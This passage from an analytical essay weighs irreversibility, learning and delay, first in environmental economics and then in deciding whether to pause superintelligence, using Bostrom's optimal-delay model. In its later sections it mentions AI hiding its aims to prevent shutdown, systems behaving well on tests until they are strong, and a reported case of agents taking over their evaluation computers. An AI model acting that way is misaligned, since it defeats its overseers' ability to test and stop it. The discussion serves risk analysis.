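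Economists who have modelled this conflict have reached different answers. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes a tension between emitting less now, in case the damage is permanent, and investing less in pollution control, in case the equipment is wasted. According to Pindyck, Kolstad found that if controls involve no sunk cost, faster learning calls for lower emissions now, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would have expected. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning can call for either lower or higher emissions now.

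In Pindyck's own model, the sunk cost of cutting emissions usually makes waiting the better choice. In his main example, a government can pay $2 billion, all of it sunk, to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year of a pollutant that decays by 2 per cent a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. That figure changes unpredictably, by roughly 20 per cent in a typical year, but its expected value stays at $20. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, ending the emissions now is worth $2.5 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion. The option of ending them later is worth more, at $0.78 billion, so the government should wait. If it simply compared benefit with cost, it would act once the annual harm exceeded $16 a ton, but in Pindyck's model it should wait until the harm reaches $32.

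The sunk cost has the larger effect because the harm per ton may fall after the government has paid, and the government cannot then recover its money. More persistent pollution weakens this result but does not reverse it. By Pindyck's formula, the threshold for a pollutant that never decays would be about $21, so the government should still wait at $20. Pindyck also let the government cut emissions in stages, and found that greater uncertainty still called for smaller initial cuts.

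Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reached a very different result by changing what is uncertain. Their planner also pays a sunk cost for a single permanent cut in emissions, but does not know how the amount of pollutant in the environment will change. Damage rises more than proportionally with that amount. If the uncertainty is small, either irreversibility can outweigh the other, depending on how the cost of the cut compares with the damage it prevents. If the uncertainty is large enough, the planner should cut emissions immediately.

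Arithmetic explains much of the difference. If damage is the square of the amount of pollutant, an amount certain to be 100 does damage of 10,000, but an amount equally likely to be 50 or 150 does 12,500 on average. Greater uncertainty therefore raises the expected damage, while the cost of the cut stays the same. This would strengthen the case for cutting even if the government could never revisit its decision, so the effect does not depend on keeping options open. In Pindyck's example, by contrast, greater uncertainty leaves the expected damage unchanged and only makes the option to wait more valuable.

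Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, argues that greater uncertainty, and faster progress in resolving it, raise both the cost of committing to a policy now and the benefit of doing so. Saying "the science is uncertain" is therefore not enough to justify either acting now or waiting.

### When the choice is how much

The irreversibility effect can fail even without sunk costs. The model in Ulph and Ulph's *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) does not include irreversible investment. Its only irreversibility is that emissions cannot be negative, so countries cannot take back what they have already emitted. In the working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph adapted an empirical model of warming and found that, for most parameter values, countries should cut emissions *less* now if they expect to learn more about the damage later.

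This can happen because emissions are a matter of degree. A government cannot use the study once it has built the dam, but one that has emitted somewhat more this decade can respond to bad news by emitting less in the next. Knowing it can adjust later may make it less worried about today's emissions.

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a condition for determining whether the prospect of learning more favours more or less caution now. Suppose that the chance of severe warming is 50 per cent today and that research will move it to either 90 or 10 per cent. For each of these three beliefs, one can calculate how much an extra ton emitted today would worsen the best outcome that people could still achieve later. If the average of the figures for 90 and 10 per cent is higher than the figure for 50 per cent, the prospect of the research is a reason to emit less now, and if the average is lower,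 it is a reason to emit more. Epstein's theorem gives a general answer when this comparison has the same result for every possible shift in beliefs. Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet his condition in either direction, so the theorem gives no answer for that model.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked what preferences would make the prospect of learning a reason for caution. They compared two imagined societies that consume a free good, part of which lingers and may prove toxic. Both societies face the same risk but expect research of different quality.

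Better research has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. It lets them match their later consumption to the danger, so they expect to be better off and can consume more now. But it also makes their later consumption depend more on what the research finds, which makes the future less predictable, and people may consume less now to prepare for it.

Which effect is stronger depends on people's risk aversion and prudence. Risk aversion reflects how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and prudence is their tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. If *v* is the value of consumption, economists measure risk aversion by −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence by −*v*‴/*v*″. Gollier and colleagues found that better research guarantees lower consumption now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

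In the family of preferences that economists use most often, risk aversion at a consumption level *c* is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*. The condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, so γ must be below 1. Someone whose γ is 1 gains equally from every doubling of consumption, and someone with a higher γ gains less from each doubling than from the one before. Gollier and colleagues reported estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so nobody can assume that the condition holds. They also noted that many climate models set γ at 1, where learning has an effect only through irreversibility. They suggested that this might explain why learning hardly mattered in those models.

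Their simulations with γ at 0.5 compared no research with research that would move even odds of high toxicity to 70 or 30 per cent. The prospect of this research lowered the best level of current consumption from 10 to 4, and to below 2 if people could not remove what they had already put into the environment. With γ at 2, better research raised current consumption, but when irreversibility was added, some improvements in research lowered it and others raised it. Irreversibility always favoured caution, although the opposing effect of better research was sometimes stronger.

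In these models, irreversibility matters only if people might later want to remove more of the substance than they emit. Gollier and colleagues thought this unlikely for carbon dioxide. Many of the emissions pathways the IPCC has since assessed involve net removal, so irreversibility may matter more than it seemed to in 2000, unless removal becomes cheap.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect holds more widely than this literature suggests. They object that the condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Gollier and colleagues were asking when *every* improvement in research would call for caution, and their condition is necessary for that. A society that does not meet the condition may still have reason to be cautious in the case of a particular risk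 and a particular piece of research.

Narain and colleagues also define the irreversibility effect more broadly. Under their definition, it holds when the prospect of learning moves the first choice closer to the most flexible one, which may be a larger amount. They discuss a firm that must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm can produce the widest range of output with few machines. If they cannot, having many machines gives it more flexibility. Epstein had treated this case as a failure of the effect because the prospect of learning sometimes leads the firm to buy more machines. Under the broader definition, the effect holds because the firm moves towards flexibility in each case.

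The broader definition keeps the principle valid but makes it harder to apply. Anyone can follow the advice to do less of what they cannot undo, but to stay close to the most flexible choice, they must first work out which choice that is.

Even under the broader definition, the effect can fail when benefits in one year are a poor substitute for benefits in another. Narain and colleagues consider a saver who will learn next year what return an investment will pay. A saver who does not mind when the money is spent will save more now, to have plenty to invest if the return is good. But a saver who wants a steady income may save less, because the information will already make the later years better. In simulations, they varied this wish for steadiness separately from risk aversion and found that the wish for steadiness, not risk aversion, caused the failure. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2007)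 kept the exception in the published article, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*.

They regard the exception as somewhat special, since analysts usually just add up benefits over time. But it is ordinary for necessities, because a good harvest in 2060 cannot feed people who are hungry in 2030. The prospect of better information is a weaker reason for delay when waiting would deprive people of something they need every year.

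### When people learn only by acting

Sometimes the only way to learn is to try. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, give the example of a country that may have oil underground. Nobody can be sure without drilling, and drilling deeper makes finding out more likely. They use the term "testing value" for the gain from being able to learn this way, beyond whatever people would learn by waiting.

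A variant of the dam example shows how large this value can be. Suppose no study can reveal how badly a dam would damage the river, but engineers can find out by damming one small tributary, at a permanent loss of 5. Building the main dam now is still worth 22, and waiting without a trial is worth only 12. Running the trial and building only in the good case is worth 60 − 5 = 55. The testing value is therefore 55 − 22 = 33, and the government should take a small irreversible step now because of what it will learn.

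In an earlier model, A. Myrick Freeman had assumed that any development, however little, would reveal everything, so it was never best to leave the whole area untouched at first. Attanasi and Montesano instead made the chance of learning rise with the amount developed, which suits the oil example better. They found that testing often favours developing part of an area, whereas the value of waiting always favours developing all of it or none.

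The value of testing can lead to more preservation. A decision-maker who would otherwise have cleared a whole forest may clear a corner first and stop if the results are bad.

A trial has to be small in its consequences as well as its size. Damming a tributary as a trial leaves the main river intact, but a field trial of mirror bacteria could spread the organism everywhere from a single flask. For such a technology, the smallest informative trial may be as risky as full use, so the argument for testing does not support releasing it.

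The economist Joshua Gans applied this reasoning to AI in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), a response to proposals to delay adoption until people understand the harms. He argues that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. If knowledge of the harms accumulates at the same rate however many people use AI, slow adoption limits the damage without delaying that knowledge. If regulators learn from people's use of AI, slow adoption also delays the discovery of problems. Gans found that this second kind of learning generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner and regulators can respond sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can later reverse it.

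This is a good argument about harms that appear gradually and can be corrected. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly refuses loans to people in certain postcodes. The bank may discover this only by using the system, and can then withdraw it and compensate the applicants. The argument is much weaker for a harm that is severe the first time it occurs, because the bank or developer would learn of the danger only once the loss had happened. It fails completely for a harm that leaves nobody able to respond. Developers can also learn some things by testing a finished system before releasing it, so they have less need to release it in order to learn.

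### Technologies that become harder to change

Learning from use creates a further problem, because people come to depend on what they use. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time they understand its effects, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, the motor car, an early British royal commission thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised on untarred roads. By the time people understood the larger effects, they had built suburbs, shops and workplaces that they could reach only by car.

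Waiting for evidence can also close off a regulator's options. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the design of a new technology will prove harmful. Changing the design would cost 10 this year, and the cost doubles every year. If the evidence takes three years to arrive, the change will then cost 80, so waiting costs 20 on average, without counting the harm done in the meantime. Changing the design now for 10 is cheaper, even though the change will probably prove unnecessary. If the evidence will arrive in one year, the average cost of waiting is only 5, and it may be better to wait.

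Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies and policies whose mistakes people can detect early and correct easily. For example, a city that wants to try driverless taxis could keep its bus routes and license the taxis for two years. If it sold the bus depots first, it would learn just as much about the taxis but be less able to act on the results. The dilemma is weaker for products that remain easy to withdraw. But someone who proposes to "wait and see" before regulating should be able to say how difficult change will be after the wait.

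### Which way to lean

Whether the prospect of learning favours acting now or waiting depends on which choice would make later information more valuable. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, apply this comparison to pollution that may irreversibly damage a lake. If a regulator makes a town treat its sewage and later learns that the lake was never in danger, the town can stop. If the regulator waits, it may learn of the danger only after another species has replaced the trout. The information is worth more after acting, so the prospect of it strengthens the case for treating the sewage now.

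If the trout are already past saving, no discovery about how to protect them will help, and this reason for treatment disappears. If most of the cost of treatment goes into building the plant, the money cannot be recovered on learning that the lake was safe, which counts in favour of waiting.

To make the comparison for a new technology, a decision-maker needs to know how much of each possible loss people could later undo, and what undoing it would cost. They also need to know whether the important information will come from research or only from use, how much harm the smallest informative trial could do, and how quickly people will come to depend on the technology. If they are choosing how much to do, they need to know whether gains in later years can make up for losses now.

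It might make sense to start early with a program that helps doctors read X-rays, because five hospitals could try it while radiologists check every result, and any hospital could drop it within a day. The same reasoning favours keeping a self-replicating organism that nobody could recall in the laboratory, or not making it.

Fisher and Hanemann treat the result as a correction to the ordinary estimate of benefits and costs. If nobody can say whether information would be worth more after acting or after waiting, there is no correction to make, and the decision has to rest on that estimate alone.

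## The long-run case for delaying dangerous technology

A technology that could destroy humanity puts at risk everyone who might ever live. When the stakes are that large, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour delay even if nobody learns anything by waiting, provided the delay makes the technology safer. Bostrom (2003) gives the best-known version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste*, though he begins by arguing that delay causes enormous losses.

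### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom starts from the fact that humanity is not yet using the stars. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. Each century of delay in settling it would then prevent about that many lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If computers could run human minds, delay would prevent about 10²⁹ lives a second.

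Bostrom argues against developing technology as fast as possible, because a delay only postpones space settlement, whereas an existential catastrophe prevents it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last for years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

He does not set out the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years, all equally good, and humanity has a 99 per cent chance of reaching it by going ahead now and a 100 per cent chance if it waits. Going ahead loses an average of 1 per cent of the future, or ten million years, so any shorter delay is worthwhile. If waiting instead raised the chance from 50 to 51 per cent, it would justify a delay of almost 20 million years, because a delay loses nothing in the cases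 where humanity would have died out anyway. When survival is close to certain, as in the first example, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in 100 million.

These numbers depend on adding up lives and counting distant ones almost as much as present ones. Bostrom says his conclusion holds even with some discounting of the future, but the figure of ten million years holds only if the discount rate is tiny. At 1 per cent a year, a one-year delay loses about 1 per cent of the total value, so reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about one year. The numbers also assume a long future. With a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, as in the earlier comparison with dictatorship, the same reduction would justify a delay of only about ten years.

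The most important assumption in Bostrom's calculation is that the delay is temporary, so the loss is some years of a future that still happens. If a halt removed a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe but had a 1 per cent chance of never ending, it would gain nothing. The calculation also shows how long a delay a given reduction in risk would justify, but not that delay reduces risk. A pause that made the eventual launch slightly more dangerous would be a terrible mistake by the same arithmetic.

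Bostrom argues that someone who wants the largest total of good lives should always choose safety over speed, but that someone with a person-affecting view has to balance the two. On such a view, extinction is bad only because of what it does to people who exist or will exist anyway. When he wrote, extinction would have cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives, which would make preventing it very important, but comparable to fighting poverty and disease. If advanced technology might let some living people survive for an extremely long time, they would lose far more from extinction, but also far more from delay, since many would die of old age before the technology arrived.

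### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It should then spend a long time working out what is valuable before it tries to fulfil its potential. He calls this second stage the long reflection and suggests that it might take centuries or more. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a research agenda that suggests it could take perhaps tens of thousands of years, and the philosopher William MacAskill has mentioned a million.

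The agenda gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that might deserve such a wait. Settlers who had left for thousands of star systems would be hard to call back if people later concluded they had been wrong about, say, which beings can suffer. A superintelligence that permanently enforced the values of the 2020s would create the same difficulty, even if it did exactly what its makers wanted. In both cases, people would be waiting for information about values.

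The economist Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objects that practically irreversible change is common. Many small choices in the same direction add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks it would amount to world government. He also argues that people would get used to a static world during the wait and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it, perhaps for ever.

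*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress, which would weaken the abilities the long reflection depends on.

Ord's proposal is narrower than the one Hanson attacks. He asks humanity only to be confident enough of its broad aims before each step that might be irrevocable, not to finish its moral philosophy before doing anything else. Languages, cities and religions could go on changing while humanity delayed launching starships. This answers much of Hanson's first objection, but it requires someone to distinguish irreversible steps from those that are very expensive to reverse. As the earlier hard cases showed, that distinction is often unclear, and an authority strong enough to enforce it might also be able to change it.

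Defenders can also reply that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction. That is probably true, but it does not help us choose between a reflection that might never end and a future that might go well without one.

More time may not produce better values, either. *The Long (Self-)Correction* proposes the related idea that people are currently too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies, because they lack a workable moral framework, are bad at long-term strategy and do not realise how bad they are. Correcting these flaws would take a long time and might not succeed. On this view, a thousand years of argument among people with the same flaws could make them more confident without making them wiser.

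The order of Ord's stages limits how his proposal applies to AI, because the reflection begins after humanity has reached safety and so cannot be the means of reaching it. If superintelligence arrives before then, Ord's reasoning still gives its makers a reason not to launch it in a way that settles questions later generations could answer better.

### A model of gradual adoption

Besides launching a technology or holding it back, society can let it spread through the economy one sector at a time. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled how fast that spread should be.

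In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, but nobody knows at first whether this will happen. If it does, some sectors that have already switched cannot go back, and the damage there continues. The irreversibility is therefore in a sector's use of the technology. They suggest that secondary schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

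Society learns about the risk by watching whether a disaster happens. In the main numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever come and, if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is still coming. By Bayes' rule, it falls to about 8 per cent after 20 such years and about 3 per cent after 40.

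A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss from being trapped:

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη [ *Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ) ]

Here *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the rates at which they improve, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the total loss from then on for a sector that cannot switch back, where δ is the damage and ρ is the discount rate.

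In the example, half of the sectors that have switched would be trapped, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, the formula implies that the least harmful sectors should switch after about 18 years and the most harmful after about 43. If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent, the least harmful sectors should switch after about 9 years, but the most harmful should wait about 59.

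If a technology's damage would exceed its benefits, the technology should take longer to reach every sector when it improves faster. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. The other, which resembles Bostrom's argument, is that when output grows quickly, more of its total value lies in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. Where the damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

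Firms will generally adopt a dangerous technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, since a social media company might profit from AI-made disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest that regulators could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster becomes unlikely.

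The figures of roughly 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and some of the wait comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. A more important assumption in the model is that a disaster becomes apparent at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. If people could discover the harms only through use, as in one of Gans's cases, some early adoption would be worth more. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that possibility to future work.

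Gradual adoption also protects society only if the damage stays in the sectors that have adopted the technology. A school can protect its pupils from a bad teaching program by not using it, but it cannot protect them from a superintelligence that has escaped from a laboratory.

### Is superintelligence a one-way door?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will have only one attempt at controlling AI that is strong enough to overpower people. Engineers can test their methods of control on weaker AI, but must eventually rely on them with the stronger kind. If the methods fail then, nobody will be able to correct them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a position paper written with Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that we should expect failure because superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals, and those goals would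 very likely be the wrong ones.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, also warned in December 2025 of an irreversible loss of control, which it described as a worst case. Similar warnings from industry are often less specific. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, described humanity as approaching a "point of no return", but that is the outlet's paraphrase. In the post it quotes, Wang warned that people may lose control and said he strongly believed a good outcome was possible. Such a loss would be irreversible only if people could not regain control.

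A developer can delete an AI model after training it, as long as nobody else has a copy. Creating the model becomes irreversible once it can prevent people from shutting it down, and people might not notice when this happens if the model hid its aims.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adapt slowly even when inventions come quickly. Organisations would not hand important decisions to a system until it had proved reliable in less important ones. They could also limit its access, monitor it and stop it. Errors would therefore show up while still small, and society should focus on getting better at recovering from them.

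This argument is strong for AI in hospitals, banks and courts, where someone has to decide to use it, but it applies less well inside an AI company. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI development could get out of control once AI can automate all AI research. They suggest this could happen quietly in a laboratory, so it would not depend on institutions such as hospitals adopting AI.

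The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker offers another reason to expect that people would have time to react: an intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander quotes this argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* and replies that successive models have plainly become more intelligent and will at some point surpass people. He may be right, but that doesn't settle how suddenly they could become dangerous. A system that had to run slow experiments in the physical world would give people more chances to notice it than one that could do everything on a computer.

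Recent evidence partly supports each side. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, discusses AI agents that took over the computers running their evaluation while OpenAI was testing them. He argues that the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't aim to take over fully or see people as obstacles. Nobody had decided to trust those agents with that power, which counts against the idea that AI will gain power only as it earns trust. But the incident was also a warning that people survived and could study, so developers have had at least one chance to learn from a failure. It is weak evidence about whether they could recover from a failure involving a much more capable system.

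How much this dispute matters depends on the value of the distant future. Suppose there is only a 1 per cent chance that superintelligence would end in an irreversible catastrophe, and that a ten-year delay would remove a tenth of that risk. By Bostrom's reckoning, that reduction would justify a delay of about a million years. On that view, the decision depends mainly on whether delay would lower the risk or raise it, and hardly at all on whether the risk is 1 per cent or 50. The probability matters much more to someone who discounts the future or cares mainly about people alive today.

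### Evidence that arrives too late

Irving (2026) challenges the third premise of the argument for waiting in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, because he doubts that waiting will bring decisive information in time. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, a research organisation. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, though he does not mean the figure to be precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. He concludes that the time to pause is now.

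Irving's point about timing requires only that the most informative test of a superintelligence might be to let it act freely, which nobody could undo. The point does not depend on his estimate of the probability of extinction, which critics may distrust. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists treat predictions by people in the industry as expert knowledge and ignore critics who reject the industry's framing of the subject. Building AI indeed does not enable anyone to measure the probability of extinction.

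If he is right, "wait for proof before slowing down" is bad advice, because only the catastrophe itself would provide the proof. But his point also weakens the usual argument for a pause. People who stop building AI until they know whether it is safe may never find out, since the pause prevents the only test that would settle the question. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that certainty will not come and argue for acting without it. Their position is closer to refusing the technology until people understand it than to waiting for a particular result.

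A pause can be worthwhile even if the evidence it produces is not decisive. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026), Irving says that AI companies' plans for making superintelligence safe might work, but that compelling evidence is lacking. Researchers could use a pause to find out which methods deserve trust.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a planned system has a 50 per cent chance of being lethal, and that a new test would catch 70 per cent of lethal systems and wrongly reject 10 per cent of safe ones. A system that passes has a 25 per cent chance of being lethal. If it passes a second independent test of the same quality, the chance falls to 10 per cent, and after a third it is just under 4 per cent. These results would not prove the system safe, but together they could change a decision.

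The calculation works only if the tests fail for different reasons. If every test misses systems that behave well until they are strong enough that they no longer need to, the second and third tests add nothing and the risk stays at 25 per cent. The same problem affects the learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Years without a disaster are reassuring only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused one by then, and an AI still too weak to take over would not have caused one, whether or not it was dangerous.

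Late evidence is also a problem for a more modest request from the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published the text of a 2026 statement whose signatories include the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It says that society may need "the option to buy time" if AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control it. But if governments wait for decisive evidence before using that option, and Irving is right about when that evidence will appear, they will act too late. Christiano therefore thinks that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance they would need to stop later.

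## What waiting costs

A pause can make superintelligence safer and still do more harm than good. The fifth premise of the argument for waiting rules this out, and Bostrom has tested that premise in more detail than anyone else. The harm that matters most in his calculations is the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, or about 62 million a year. He thinks a superintelligence with the right aims could help cure diseases and reverse ageing, so a year's delay would mean failing to prevent many of those deaths.

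Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery. A patient with severe heart disease might live for several more months without an operation, while the daily risk of a fatal attack slowly grows. Surgery might kill the patient at once or give them many healthy years. It can make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but not for ever. Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette instead, but someone playing Russian roulette would be safe if they put the gun down.

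### Launch now or never

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view for these calculations, so they count only people who are alive today. In his simplest model, humanity launches superintelligence now or never. The average person has about 40 years left without it. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, and someone who always faced it would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

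(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. A 95 per cent risk meets this condition, because a one in twenty chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average.

The highest acceptable risk depends on how much longer superintelligence would let people live. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, that limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom considers an estimate of 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but nobody has shown that any medicine could stop ageing.

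### The best delay

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln [ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *t*\* is the delay in years, ln is the natural logarithm, and *p*₀ is the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before a launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 0.025, and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. The rate of safety progress, *r*, is −ln(1 − *g*), where *g* is the fraction of the remaining risk that research removes each year. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

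The formula compares the benefit of one more year of research with the deaths during that year. The benefit shrinks as the risk falls, because each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The delays in this table are Bostrom's, and the risks at launch follow from his formula.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
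|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | None | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 19% |

In the second row, launching at once gives people an average of 700 more years, and waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910. Waiting 37 years, until the risk is down to 1 per cent, gives them only about 570, because three fifths of the people alive today would die first. The last row has the same risk at launch as the second, 19 per cent, but its system starts at 20 per cent and reaches that level within months.

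The best delay is shorter when progress is very slow or very fast. If a 50 per cent risk falls by 1 per cent a year, a year's research raises the chance of a successful launch by half a percentage point. But each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, and so a 1.25 per cent chance of missing a launch that would have succeeded, which makes waiting a net loss. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, waiting is well worth it, but hardly any risk is left after two years. For an initial risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives a longest delay of about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 per cent a year.

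The model probably overstates how many people would die in the first few years of delay. It assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die every year, but the 62 million who actually die each year are less than 1 per cent of the world's population, because most people alive today will die decades from now. If the formula used the current death rate, the best delay in the second row would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. Under Bostrom's other assumptions, the right answer is between these figures, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

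Bostrom also varies what people want. If they discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the distant centuries they might gain count for less, and the best delay in the second row rises to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the delay falls to 6.7 years. Adding a typical aversion to gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 8.4 years. The same changes have a much larger effect in the first row, where safety progress is slow, taking the best delay from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to 4.4 years. Someone who expects slow progress therefore cannot get much guidance from the model without first deciding how to value the future.

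### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The formula assumes that safety research goes at a constant pace. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have a finished system to study, and to slow down after they have made the easiest improvements. His next model therefore has two stages: the time until someone can build the system, and a deliberate pause between building it and putting it to wide use.

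In one scenario, the stage before the system exists lasts five years, and research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 3.6 months, then 25 per cent a year for one year, 10 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that. If the risk would be 50 per cent today, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, by which time the risk is about 15 per cent. If it would be 20 per cent, the best pause lasts 3.6 months.

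These two pauses, like many others in Bostrom's results, end exactly when one of the bursts of fast progress ends. So the length of these pauses depends heavily on how long he assumes each burst will last. He has reasons for expecting the bursts, but no data on their length.

If people can also shorten the first stage, doing so is often best under the model. Bostrom sums up the overall advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same scenario, with a risk of 20 per cent today, the best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

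A developer can follow the second half of that advice only if it can stop. Bostrom notes that the current leader is only a few months ahead, so a company that hurried to finish might not have time for a 1.3-year pause before a rival launched. The finished system also has to stay under control while people study it, and the OpenAI agents in Christiano's example did not.

In the version of the model with safety tests, the finished system may have a risk of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, all equally likely, so the average is 50 per cent. Researchers test it each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and its chance of failing a test equals its risk at the time. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a pass then lowers it to about 24 per cent and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent.

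The best plan usually includes a short pause, and the launch comes within a year or two unless the system started out very dangerous. Bostrom says the tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. These tests, like those discussed earlier, would be much less useful if dangerous systems behaved well until they grew strong.

### Who pays for the delay

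The old and the ill are the most likely to die during a pause, and people whose lives are hard have the least to lose if a launch goes wrong. Bostrom therefore argues that these groups should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off favors launching sooner. An old person might want to wait for a grandchild's sake, but Bostrom expects such wishes to roughly cancel out, since young people also care about their parents and grandparents.

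Bostrom considers the "full cup" view, which would favour a much longer delay. It holds that a life of about seventy years is complete and that further years add little. Older people would then gain little from a launch, while younger people could lose most of a normal life. He replies that extra years now seem unattractive because old age so often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would have given up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it didn't cover choices that put other people's remaining time at risk.

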